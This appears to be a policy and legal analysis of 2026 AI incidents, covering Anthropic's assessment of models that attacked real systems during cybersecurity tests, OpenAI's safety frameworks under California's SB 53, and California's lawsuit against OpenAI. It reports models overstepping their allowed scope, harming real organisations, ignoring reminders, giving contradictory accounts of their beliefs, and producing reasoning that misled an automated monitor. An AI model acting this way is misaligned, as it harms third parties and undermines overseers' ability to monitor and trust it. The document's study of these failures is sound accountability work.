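For its July label, Anthropic relied heavily on what the models had written in their reasoning. The models often described the internet as simulated, so Anthropic concluded that they had made an arguably reasonable mistake. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on the model's own account. It now identified two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness,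 a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

To test for bias, the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results the model had seen during the incident, one at a time, and asked whether each came from a real system. The copies classified 79% of the results as probably real. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence that way only three times, about 1% of the time.

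The comparison is slightly unfair, because the copies had to answer a direct question and the original model did not. In 27% of cases, the original model hadn't commented on whether the system was real. But in 72% it had described real results as part of a simulation, which is hard to explain without some bias. The gap was smaller for the research model, which read 31% of the evidence as real while it was considering the question, compared with 66% for a separate copy.

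The evidence of recklessness comes from replaying the incidents. Researchers restarted a model partway through a run, changed what it had just seen and recorded what it did next. Shortly before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software, they added signs that the network was real. The model then said more often that the target might be real, with the share of replays rising from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs. Telling it unambiguously that the system was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, but in 22% of those replays it still looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

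Reminders of the task's limits also lost their effect quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns had followed the reminder.

Opus 4.7 failed differently, recognising that the company was real but assuming that it was part of the exercise. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, and the model still engaged with the real site in about two thirds of replays. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, and a direct prohibition reduced it to zero. When researchers asked the model whether it was authorised, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they asked who had authorised it, it always answered that nobody had. It was reckless because it attacked without first checking who had authorised it.

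In July, Anthropic had treated the research model's decision to stop as a reason for cautious optimism about newer models. When researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred actions. If its decisions were closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. The same model gave up the task every time when researchers offered it a way to quit without penalty soon after its target disappeared, so part of the problem was that the test gave it no acceptable way to fail.

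A separate incident makes it harder to blame the misconfiguration alone. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

The case for calling Mythos 5 misaligned is strong, though the figures from replays are less certain than the incidents themselves. Replays start after the model has taken many questionable steps, which may encourage it to continue. Anthropic also built new exercises with no legitimate solution. These were simulated, so a model that called its surroundings fake was right. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

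### Why Anthropic found no concealment

Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had tried to hide evidence of its actions, evade oversight or coordinate with other agents. It also did not find that they were pursuing any goal beyond the exercise they had been given. The models wrote out their plans in reasoning that Anthropic could read, and one repeatedly tried to quit.

It is less clear whether Mythos 5 was candid about what it thought. When researchers paused the run and asked about possible harm, the model acknowledged some chance of it 13% of the time, or 27% when they described the answer as a private note that the operators would not see. When it did acknowledge this and researchers asked why it was continuing, it switched in 56% of cases to saying that everything was certainly simulated. Anthropic points out that such contradictory answers can't all be honest reports.

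Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the translation suggested that the environment was real. These tools can produce made-up content, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

Biased reasoning can have the same effect as deception. Anthropic tested whether one of its automated monitors, which reviews records after the event, would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the claim in the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Reasoning that regularly misleads a monitor might count as deception under the EU code, whose definition doesn't mention intent, but it would not under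 a definition that requires the model to mislead on purpose.

### What another label would change

| Label | What it requires | Where it directs the repairs | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator error | People set up or supervised the test badly | Network isolation, clearer instructions, live monitoring | Yes, in all four cases |
| Misalignment | The model pursued its task in ways its developer did not want | Training and pre-release tests | Yes, most clearly for Mythos 5 |
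| Scheming | The model covertly pursued an unintended goal | Tests that do not rely on the model's own account | Not on the evidence so far |
| Loss of control | People could not direct, correct or stop the model | Reliable ways to intervene | Only on a broad definition |

Operator error and misalignment could both have contributed to the break-ins, but they raise different questions about who was careless. If the cause was operator error, the affected companies would want to know what Anthropic and Irregular had agreed about internet access and why neither checked the connection. If the model was also misaligned, they would want to know how Anthropic trained it.

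Anthropic's explanation of Mythos 5's misalignment could matter in a negligence case. The company trained two versions of the model, one of them with a few exercises that taught it to respect boundaries, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. Anthropic suspected that these exercises made the model lazy, and it chose the version trained without them. Employees found that version much more usable, although it did slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic now believes that leaving the exercises out was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

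A claimant could present this as a choice of convenience over safety. Anthropic could reply that the difference in test scores was within the normal variation between training runs, and that it had little evidence at the time that the exercises worked. The claimant could also cite Anthropic's statement that the incidents were not a new kind of misalignment. Anthropic had already reported milder biased and reckless behaviour in documents published with earlier models, so the claimant could more easily argue that the danger was foreseeable.

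Calling the incidents scheming would affect testing the most. A model that hides its aims may do well on a test only because it recognised it as a test, and its written reasoning may be part of the deception. Anthropic would then have less reason to trust the improvement it measured in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

Whether people lost control depends on the definition. Nobody knew there was anything to stop, but Anthropic could have ended any of the runs, which lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. They therefore fall well short of the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report*. Under the EU code, the test is whether people can "reliably direct" a model, and a model that disregards a reminder after three turns arguably fails it. In the Opus 4.6 case, the test software caused the control failure by keeping the model going when it tried to stop.

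The choice of label would matter much less for incident reporting. Even a loss of control would not be reportable under California's SB 53, because there is no sign that anyone was hurt. The EU code's five-day reporting deadline applies to serious cybersecurity breaches regardless of why the model acted.

### Definitions at other developers

In September, Anthropic used "misalignment" broadly, applying it to models that were doing their assigned task. This use did not require proof that the models had a hidden goal or knew of the harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, defines misalignment more narrowly, as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. It classifies harm that the system did not foresee as a mistake.

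An evaluator applying DeepMind's definition to the four incidents would first have to establish what each model knew. Opus 4.7 knew the company was real but apparently thought it had permission. Mythos 5 could recognise real systems when it saw the evidence in isolation, yet kept saying they were simulated. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. Its broader definition keeps the classification from depending entirely on that question, but it groups a careless model with one that knowingly does harm.

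Definitions of scheming generally require concealment. Another DeepMind paper, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), defines scheming as knowingly and covertly pursuing an objective that conflicts with the developer's intentions. Its tests measure whether a model can get around oversight and reason about its own situation. A model that fails them is probably not capable of serious scheming, but one that passes may have no inclination to scheme.

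Apollo Research tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Its paper *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024) describes scheming as covertly pursuing misaligned goals while hiding true capabilities and objectives. The researchers gave models a goal, put them in situations where deceiving people would help achieve it, and recorded whether they did. The results show that a model will scheme under some conditions but give little idea of how often those conditions arise in ordinary use.

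*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and Apollo, uses a similar concept of scheming. Because hidden goals are difficult to observe, it counts covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. These are easier to score, but counting them can include a small lie about unfinished work and miss an attack that a model carries out openly. Opus 4.7 might have scored well on this measure while deleting a real user's account.

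OpenAI used much looser wording in September 2026, when it disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour. A case can meet either description without involving harm, a hidden goal or deception. Such loose wording lets a company disclose a case before it has worked out the cause, but it is a poor basis for counting incidents. Behaviour that surprised OpenAI in June might no longer be unexpected by December, so the number of unexpected cases could fall while the behaviour became more common.

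It may be better to grade incidents on more than one scale. In a progress report, METR (June 2026) plotted incidents by deceptiveness and by overreach, which is how far an agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope and boundaries. The Opus 4.7 case would probably rank high on overreach and low on deceptiveness, and nobody would have to decide whether to call it misalignment or scheming. Mythos 5 would still be hard to place because overreach, as defined, has to be knowing.

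### METR's review of the risk report

Anthropic classifies individual incidents and also assesses the overall danger from its models. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that undetected misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is very unlikely. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

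METR published its response, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

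The conclusion and the criticism are compatible. METR agrees mainly because the models have limited capabilities, and that reason weakens as models become more capable. Anthropic would then need good evidence that its models have no harmful tendencies, and METR did not find such evidence in the report.

The September assessment supports METR's doubts. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment this severe in Mythos 5. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. The risk report argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, relying partly on the company's alignment assessments. The incidents show that these assessments can miss serious problems, but they do not refute the argument, because the behaviour appeared under unusual conditions and was not pervasive. The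 report itself lists among its limitations the possibility of harmful misalignment that appears only in certain contexts.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed any part of it, but it made no redactions. Its comments led to minor changes but did not alter the conclusions.

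METR later got more access to Anthropic's information on a different subject, the use of AI to speed up AI research, but it could publish less of what it saw. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement, just as they would have had to trust Anthropic's without the assessment.

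### Developers as judges of their own models

Anthropic decided what counted as misalignment, chose the tests and graded the results. It relied heavily on language models to classify the test outputs, and its staff could not check every classification by hand. Its summary table uses colours from red to green to show how worrying each model's behaviour was, and Anthropic itself describes the table as subjective. The August risk report includes a section in which Claude reviews the assessment of the risk from Claude and Anthropic's other models.

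The change of label in September is evidence that a company can assess itself honestly. Anthropic adopted a harsher classification, published figures that reflected badly on its leading model, and admitted to a training decision that a lawyer might have advised it to keep private. An outside investigator with only the July post could not have discovered most of this.

But a company's first label can spread before the company corrects it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces criticism by Encode's Nathan Calvin of a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later walked this back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the letter better. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting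 Safety Overhaul* (OECD, 2026), an AI-generated database entry dated 1 September, likewise attributes the break-ins to a malfunction caused by misconfigured tests. The OECD says that such entries do not represent its official views, but researchers who count incidents by cause may still use them.

The letter's wording could also be narrowly defended, even after September. Anthropic still found no evidence that the models had goals of their own, so "misaligned goals" may have been the wrong description. But a member of Congress would probably have taken the sentence to mean that the models had behaved acceptably, which is not what Anthropic now believes.

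On 10 August, members of Congress asked about the incidents and about possible negligence, according to *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office. In a follow-up letter, Casar objected to Anthropic's assurance that the safeguards in its released products would have prevented the behaviour. He wrote that nobody outside the company could evaluate that claim while the company withheld the logs.

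The September results support part of the assurance, but whether the safeguards would have worked depends on which ones a customer had switched on. The classifiers that block cyberattacks in Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have stopped all three incidents that Anthropic reported in July. A different safeguard, which screens an agent's actions in Anthropic's coding product, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the research model's.

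*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might undermine human control. An auditor who checks Anthropic's work against Anthropic's definitions can therefore confirm that the company followed its own method, but not that the method would detect the failures that matter.

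Common definitions would help, but it is probably too early for a single official meaning of "misalignment" while researchers disagree about what models believe. Developers could more easily agree to report the same facts: what the model had permission to do, what it did, what signs it had that the situation was real, whether it hid anything, and what stopped it. Others could then apply their own labels. In July 2026, METR proposed giving outside investigators defined questions, suitable access and rules for sharing their findings.

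Anthropic has since signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to records from outside the period of the break-ins and to employees who may share confidential information. Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so any researcher can challenge its reading of that case. In July it said it could not yet release the other transcripts because it had to protect the organisations affected. For those incidents, outsiders still depend on Anthropic's account and whatever METR can publish.

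## OpenAI's safety framework as a legal standard

Anthropic could change its label for the break-ins within six weeks because nothing bound it to one meaning of "misalignment". A developer has less freedom with the terms in its safety framework. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of California's SB 53, requires every large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish such a framework. If a company promises in its framework to add a safeguard once a model reaches a certain level, California can enforce that promise, even though the company chose both the level and the safeguard.

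### From a promise to a penalty

The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, such as outside assessments, the security of unreleased models and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them. But whenever a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. The report summarises the catastrophic risk assessments the developer carried out under its framework, their results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps it took to comply.

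The law also bans all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. According to the California Assembly analysis, legislators added this exemption in the same late package that cut the maximum fine.

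The exemption for honest misstatements doesn't extend to the duty to follow the framework. Suppose a company promises in its framework to have every model tested by outsiders before release. It then releases a coding model without that test, because its lawyers believed the promise covered only chatbots, and announces that it followed the framework. A court might excuse the announcement as an honest mistake but still penalise the company for skipping the test. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

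A company may change its framework without anyone's approval, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It could therefore loosen a rule, release a model the next day and publish the new text three weeks later. The section does not settle whether a court should judge that release by the old text, which was public at the time, or by the new one.

### The cybersecurity thresholds

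Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two thresholds for each. A model at "High" significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm and needs safeguards before release. A model at "Critical" creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards even during development. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is a much higher threshold than SB 53 sets for catastrophic risk.

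Cybersecurity is the only category in which reaching High also calls for safeguards against misalignment. The framework sets out the High level in three columns:

| Column | Entry for High cybersecurity capability |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| Associated risk | More and larger attacks. "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that could bypass OpenAI's safeguards could also undermine its ability to manage every other risk |
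| Safeguards | Security controls, safeguards against misuse, and safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" |

Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack. The framework mentions it in its risk column but not in its safeguards column.

OpenAI appears to have kept version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in force through both of the disputes that followed. In February 2026 it promised clearer wording in future versions, and on 1 September *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 announcement. But in May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and identified it as its framework under SB 53. It is unclear which document had that status from January, when the law took effect, until May. If the Preparedness Framework did not, violating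 it in February did not automatically violate SB 53.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that the release broke SB 53, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). The group argued that the High rating had triggered safeguards against misalignment, which OpenAI did not appear to have put in place. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law.

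The two sides disagree more about whether the framework required the safeguards than about the safeguards themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the technical document published with the model, describes a system that monitors internal use after it happens. OpenAI acknowledged there that such monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to support a Safeguards Report, in which the framework requires OpenAI to justify its safeguards.

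In the same section, OpenAI called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models with both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked.

On the text alone, the Midas Project has the better argument. The safeguards column contains no condition about autonomy, and an outside reader had understood it that way long before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 LessWrong post, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cybersecurity rating, though it qualified this with "probably". A separate entry on long-range autonomy also calls for a misalignment report if a model is High in any category, so the cybersecurity entry would add little if it too applied only to autonomous models.

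OpenAI's reading fits the framework's purpose, however. The framework explains why a model skilled at hacking might endanger the company's own controls, and that explanation depends on the model being able to act alone for a long time. The framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can make to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. But this second point can also be used against OpenAI. If a Safeguards Report is where OpenAI should demonstrate lack of autonomy, then demonstrating it is a way of meeting the requirement, and OpenAI should have written the report.

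Even under OpenAI's interpretation, someone had to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no robust test for this, so it relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgement. The system card reports that the model's performance in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and that US government testers saw it make progress after tens of hours of work. However, the model solved none of the challenges in an outside test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

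OpenAI also treated uncertainty about cybersecurity differently from uncertainty about autonomy. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. For autonomy, it treated the lack of evidence as enough reason to omit the safeguards. The framework doesn't clearly require the same caution in both cases, but a company that claims to be precautionary would find the difference awkward to defend in court.

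If the note in the system card changed the meaning of the Preparedness Framework, and if that document was then OpenAI's framework under SB 53, the law required OpenAI to publish a modified version with a justification by about 7 March. OpenAI's position therefore depends on the note having explained the existing rule rather than changed it. Nathan Calvin of Encode rejected that explanation, writing on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

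### The "Critical" threshold after July

The attack on Hugging Face revived the argument because OpenAI's agents had operated for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the misalignment safeguards were now that long-range autonomy was evident. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026), several AI safety experts went further and suggested that the models had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to "halt further development".

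A model can reach the Critical threshold in two ways. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Johnston thought the models met the threshold on a plain reading, but conceded that the flaws might not cover every level of severity. That objection applies only to the first way. Under the second, the dispute would be about whether the strategy was new and how well defended the targets were. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating.

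In August OpenAI concluded that another model, Astra, might be Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, but some work on Astra continued under stricter security. This response may well have complied with the framework, which promises a halt only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI therefore decides when work can resume.

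Even the framework's most dramatic commitment is thus easier to satisfy than it sounds. OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, apparently while version 2 was still in force. This would be difficult to treat as a violation because OpenAI had stated an expectation, not a commitment.

### The complaint about GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

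The second complaint concerned OpenAI's May 2026 framework, which the company itself had tied to SB 53. The framework covers four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations of the law. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no risk tiers under the new framework for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach.

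The omission matters more for some risks than for others. For cyberattacks, Tier 3 in the new framework has almost exactly the same wording as Critical in the old one, so when OpenAI called Astra Critical, it gave readers the same information a Tier 3 rating would have given them. The upper two tiers for biological and chemical weapons also match the old thresholds. The new framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation, so OpenAI could not have assigned one.

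The Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control. The new framework defines this risk much as the EU code does, but adds evasion of a developer's or user's control, and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. These additions resemble the language of SB 53.

At Tier 1, a model completes complex tasks but is less able than human experts, and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. At Tier 2, it roughly matches an expert and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. At Tier 3, it surpasses the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that it is evading human control. Each tier combines skill with stealth, and OpenAI does not explain how to classify a model whose skill and stealth fit different tiers. For example, a model that programs brilliantly but writes all its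 plans openly in its reasoning might be Tier 3 for skill and Tier 1 for stealth.

OpenAI committed to using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and described its loss-of-control tiers as largely exploratory. It did not expressly promise to publish a tier for every model. A complaint based only on a missing tier would therefore be fairly weak.

The Midas Project has a stronger argument about the transparency report. OpenAI states in its framework that it currently estimates the probability and severity of harm from loss of control. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk can arise from a model evading its developer's control, so the law requires a large developer to publish a summary of that assessment when it releases a model. OpenAI should therefore have published a summary if it assessed Astra for loss of control, and it may have failed to follow its framework if it did not. OpenAI's best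 answer is probably that its published assessment of AI self-improvement covered part of this risk, but that would not account for deception or resistance to shutdown.

No court appears to have decided either complaint by early December 2026.

### Whether legal exposure makes promises vaguer

A cautious lawyer who read the two complaints would advise a developer to promise less. The February complaint was possible only because OpenAI had written "require" next to a named safeguard. If it had promised to "consider appropriate measures", the Midas Project would have had almost nothing to compare with the system card. The fine is a modest incentive, since a single maximum penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the $500 million threshold. An official finding that a company broke its own safety rules could harm it much more, through damage to its reputation and later lawsuits.

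OpenAI's May 2026 framework partly fits this prediction. In the Preparedness Framework, a High cybersecurity rating leads to named safeguards and a Critical rating leads to a halt. The new framework repeats both capability levels as tiers but lists no specific safeguards for either, though Forlini reports that each tier has its own mitigations. OpenAI instead commits to "appropriate" mitigations and to withholding a model if the remaining risk exceeds a level OpenAI considers acceptable.

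OpenAI describes the new framework as meeting baseline legal requirements and keeps the older one partly for practices that go beyond them. The promise to halt development is in the older document, which OpenAI does not designate as its legal framework. The state might still be able to enforce that promise by arguing that the older commitments are part of the framework in substance, since OpenAI also states that the two documents "together describe" its practices.

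Fear of liability is only part of the explanation, however. Much of the new framework's structure comes from its second role as OpenAI's public summary under the EU code. It adds loss of control and manipulation, and it uses SB 53's lower figures for harm. The older framework, version 2, was not especially firm either. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) made that criticism on 29 September 2025, the day the governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and months before the law took effect.

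OpenAI has also become more precise since the summer, but in blog posts. In August it said it aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging worrying activity during training. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, mentions work on a framework for documenting the safety of training runs.

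The duty to comply with a framework probably doesn't cover blog posts, but the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk does. If OpenAI had never set up the alerts, the August post could violate that ban. If it set them up and abandoned them in October, the post would have been true when published, and California would have a much weaker case. A company that moves a precise rule from its framework to a blog post must therefore still describe its practice truthfully, but doesn't have to continue it.

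Developers still set some thresholds. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) includes thresholds for advanced autonomy and loss of control, as well as a change log. But SB 53 requires a framework to describe thresholds, so including them is weak evidence of how firmly companies will commit to acting on them.

Published terms can be checked even when they are imperfect, which is the best reply to the worry about vagueness. The Midas Project, a small outside group, built its complaints by comparing OpenAI's promises with OpenAI's own reports. If OpenAI deleted the misalignment requirement from its legal framework, anyone could compare the old text with the new, and OpenAI would have to publish a justification, which the law does not require for a purely voluntary policy.

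Such checks work well for a missing assessment or a missed deadline, but badly for a judgement such as OpenAI's view that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy, because much of the evidence is inside the company. Outsiders also cannot easily show that a safeguard was not "appropriate". A company can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, though it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

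According to the Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues, California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks must be. The state could require each framework to name, for every threshold, the test that measures it, the safeguard it triggers and the person who decides. Companies would still set the thresholds, but a threshold with no stated consequence would no longer satisfy the law.

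Courts will also affect the incentive. They often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but tend to resolve doubts about a penalty in the defendant's favour. Under SB 53, the developer that wrote the unclear framework is also the defendant. If judges gave it the benefit of the doubt, an ambiguous framework would be safer for a developer than a clear one.

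## California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other break-ins by its agents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The defendants are OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls it.

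Bonta relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older and broader than SB 53. Neither requires a "critical safety incident", so the state can sue over an attack that its own Office of Emergency Services says OpenAI had no duty to report.

### Whether the state alleges a breach of SB 53

The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials seek the abatement, or removal, of a public nuisance. The remedies also suggest that the state is not making a separate SB 53 claim. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state wants an injunction, abatement, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

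A breach of SB 53 could still support the lawsuit indirectly, because breaking almost any other law can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI did not follow its internal policies. According to Headwaters Wire, this includes the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework. But OpenAI had designated a different document as its SB 53 framework in May, so failing to follow the Preparedness Framework in July was not automatically a breach of SB 53.

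The state could lose that argument and still have a claim under the Unfair Competition Law. If OpenAI told the public that it monitored its experiments when it did not, the statement could be deceptive under that law even if no statute made the promise binding. The older law lacks SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith.

### What the state must prove

The state can win under the Unfair Competition Law by proving that a practice was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, without having to prove all three.

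A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive members of the public. The state need not show that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that anyone relied on what it said. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experiments took place under strict control and constant oversight. The exact wording of those assurances will matter, because an unmonitored internal test would not by itself make a statement about monitoring released products false.

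California courts have not settled on a single test of unfairness. One common approach weighs the harm a practice causes against its usefulness. OpenAI could argue that testers have to switch off safeguards to learn how dangerous a model is before releasing it. The state could accept that and still argue that such testing did not require an environment the agents could leave.

The penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If each of the 80 alleged losses of control counted as one violation, the two defendants would owe at most $400,000 together. If each of the 17,600 hacking actions counted, the maximum would be $88 million. Counting misleading statements could produce a much larger total, since OpenAI has more than a billion users. In a case about pelvic mesh implants, California courts counted individual misleading communications and upheld a penalty of about $302 million against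 Johnson & Johnson.

To prove public nuisance, the state must show that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in creating a condition that substantially and unreasonably interferes with a public right and affects a considerable number of people. What OpenAI knew may also matter. When California courts held paint companies liable for lead paint in homes, they relied on evidence that the companies had promoted it while knowing of the hazard.

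The nuisance claim is the more ambitious of the two. The attack is over, and an injury to a few companies is not a public nuisance, however serious it is. Bonta therefore treats OpenAI's continuing tests as the nuisance and argues that they endanger any computer connected to the internet. OpenAI can still dispute whether the public has a shared right to be free from the risk of hacking. Causation could also be difficult to prove. In 2021 a California judge rejected a nuisance claim against opioid manufacturers because the local governments had not proved that misleading marketing led to improper prescriptions.

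The state also has to show that the danger continues. Headwaters Wire reports an allegation that OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September and ended it on 1 October. A six-day pause helps the state argue that voluntary restraint is not enough, though it is weak evidence of what OpenAI fixed in that time.

### What OpenAI has acknowledged

OpenAI does not dispute that its agents attacked Hugging Face. The disagreement is mainly about what the attack says about the company.

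| Subject | What the state alleges | What OpenAI has acknowledged publicly |
|---|---|---|
| The attack | Agents running on experimental models attacked Hugging Face | Its agents carried out the attack |
| Safeguards | OpenAI deliberately left them out of its experiments | It turned them off to measure what the models could do |
| Warning signs | OpenAI "ignored or missed" them for weeks | Earlier signals could have prevented the breach |
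| Other incidents | It admitted to the state that it lost control of agents over 80 times in testing | Its reported statement on the lawsuit does not mention the number |
| Public assurances | They were misleading | Its statement does not concede this |
| Subpoenas | It withheld details of the full set of incidents | It says it has engaged constructively |

The words "ignored or missed" cover two kinds of fault. A company that ignores a sign of danger knows about the danger and carries on, while one that misses the sign may only have been careless. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI acted "knowingly", and showing that it missed the signs would not prove this.

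*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's statement to CNBC. The company described an "extensive and transparent effort to understand and address misaligned model activity". It said that it had published a technical report and an independent report, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying and disclosing further misalignment. It also complained that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

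OpenAI's statement refers to misalignment three times but never to loss of control. "Misaligned model activity" directs attention to the model's behaviour, whereas "loss of control" would describe something that happened to the company. Bonta attributes the event to the company itself, calling it "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". These phrases all describe the same agents breaking into the same servers. OpenAI would gain little legally from its preferred term, because it trained the models and is responsible for trying to align them.

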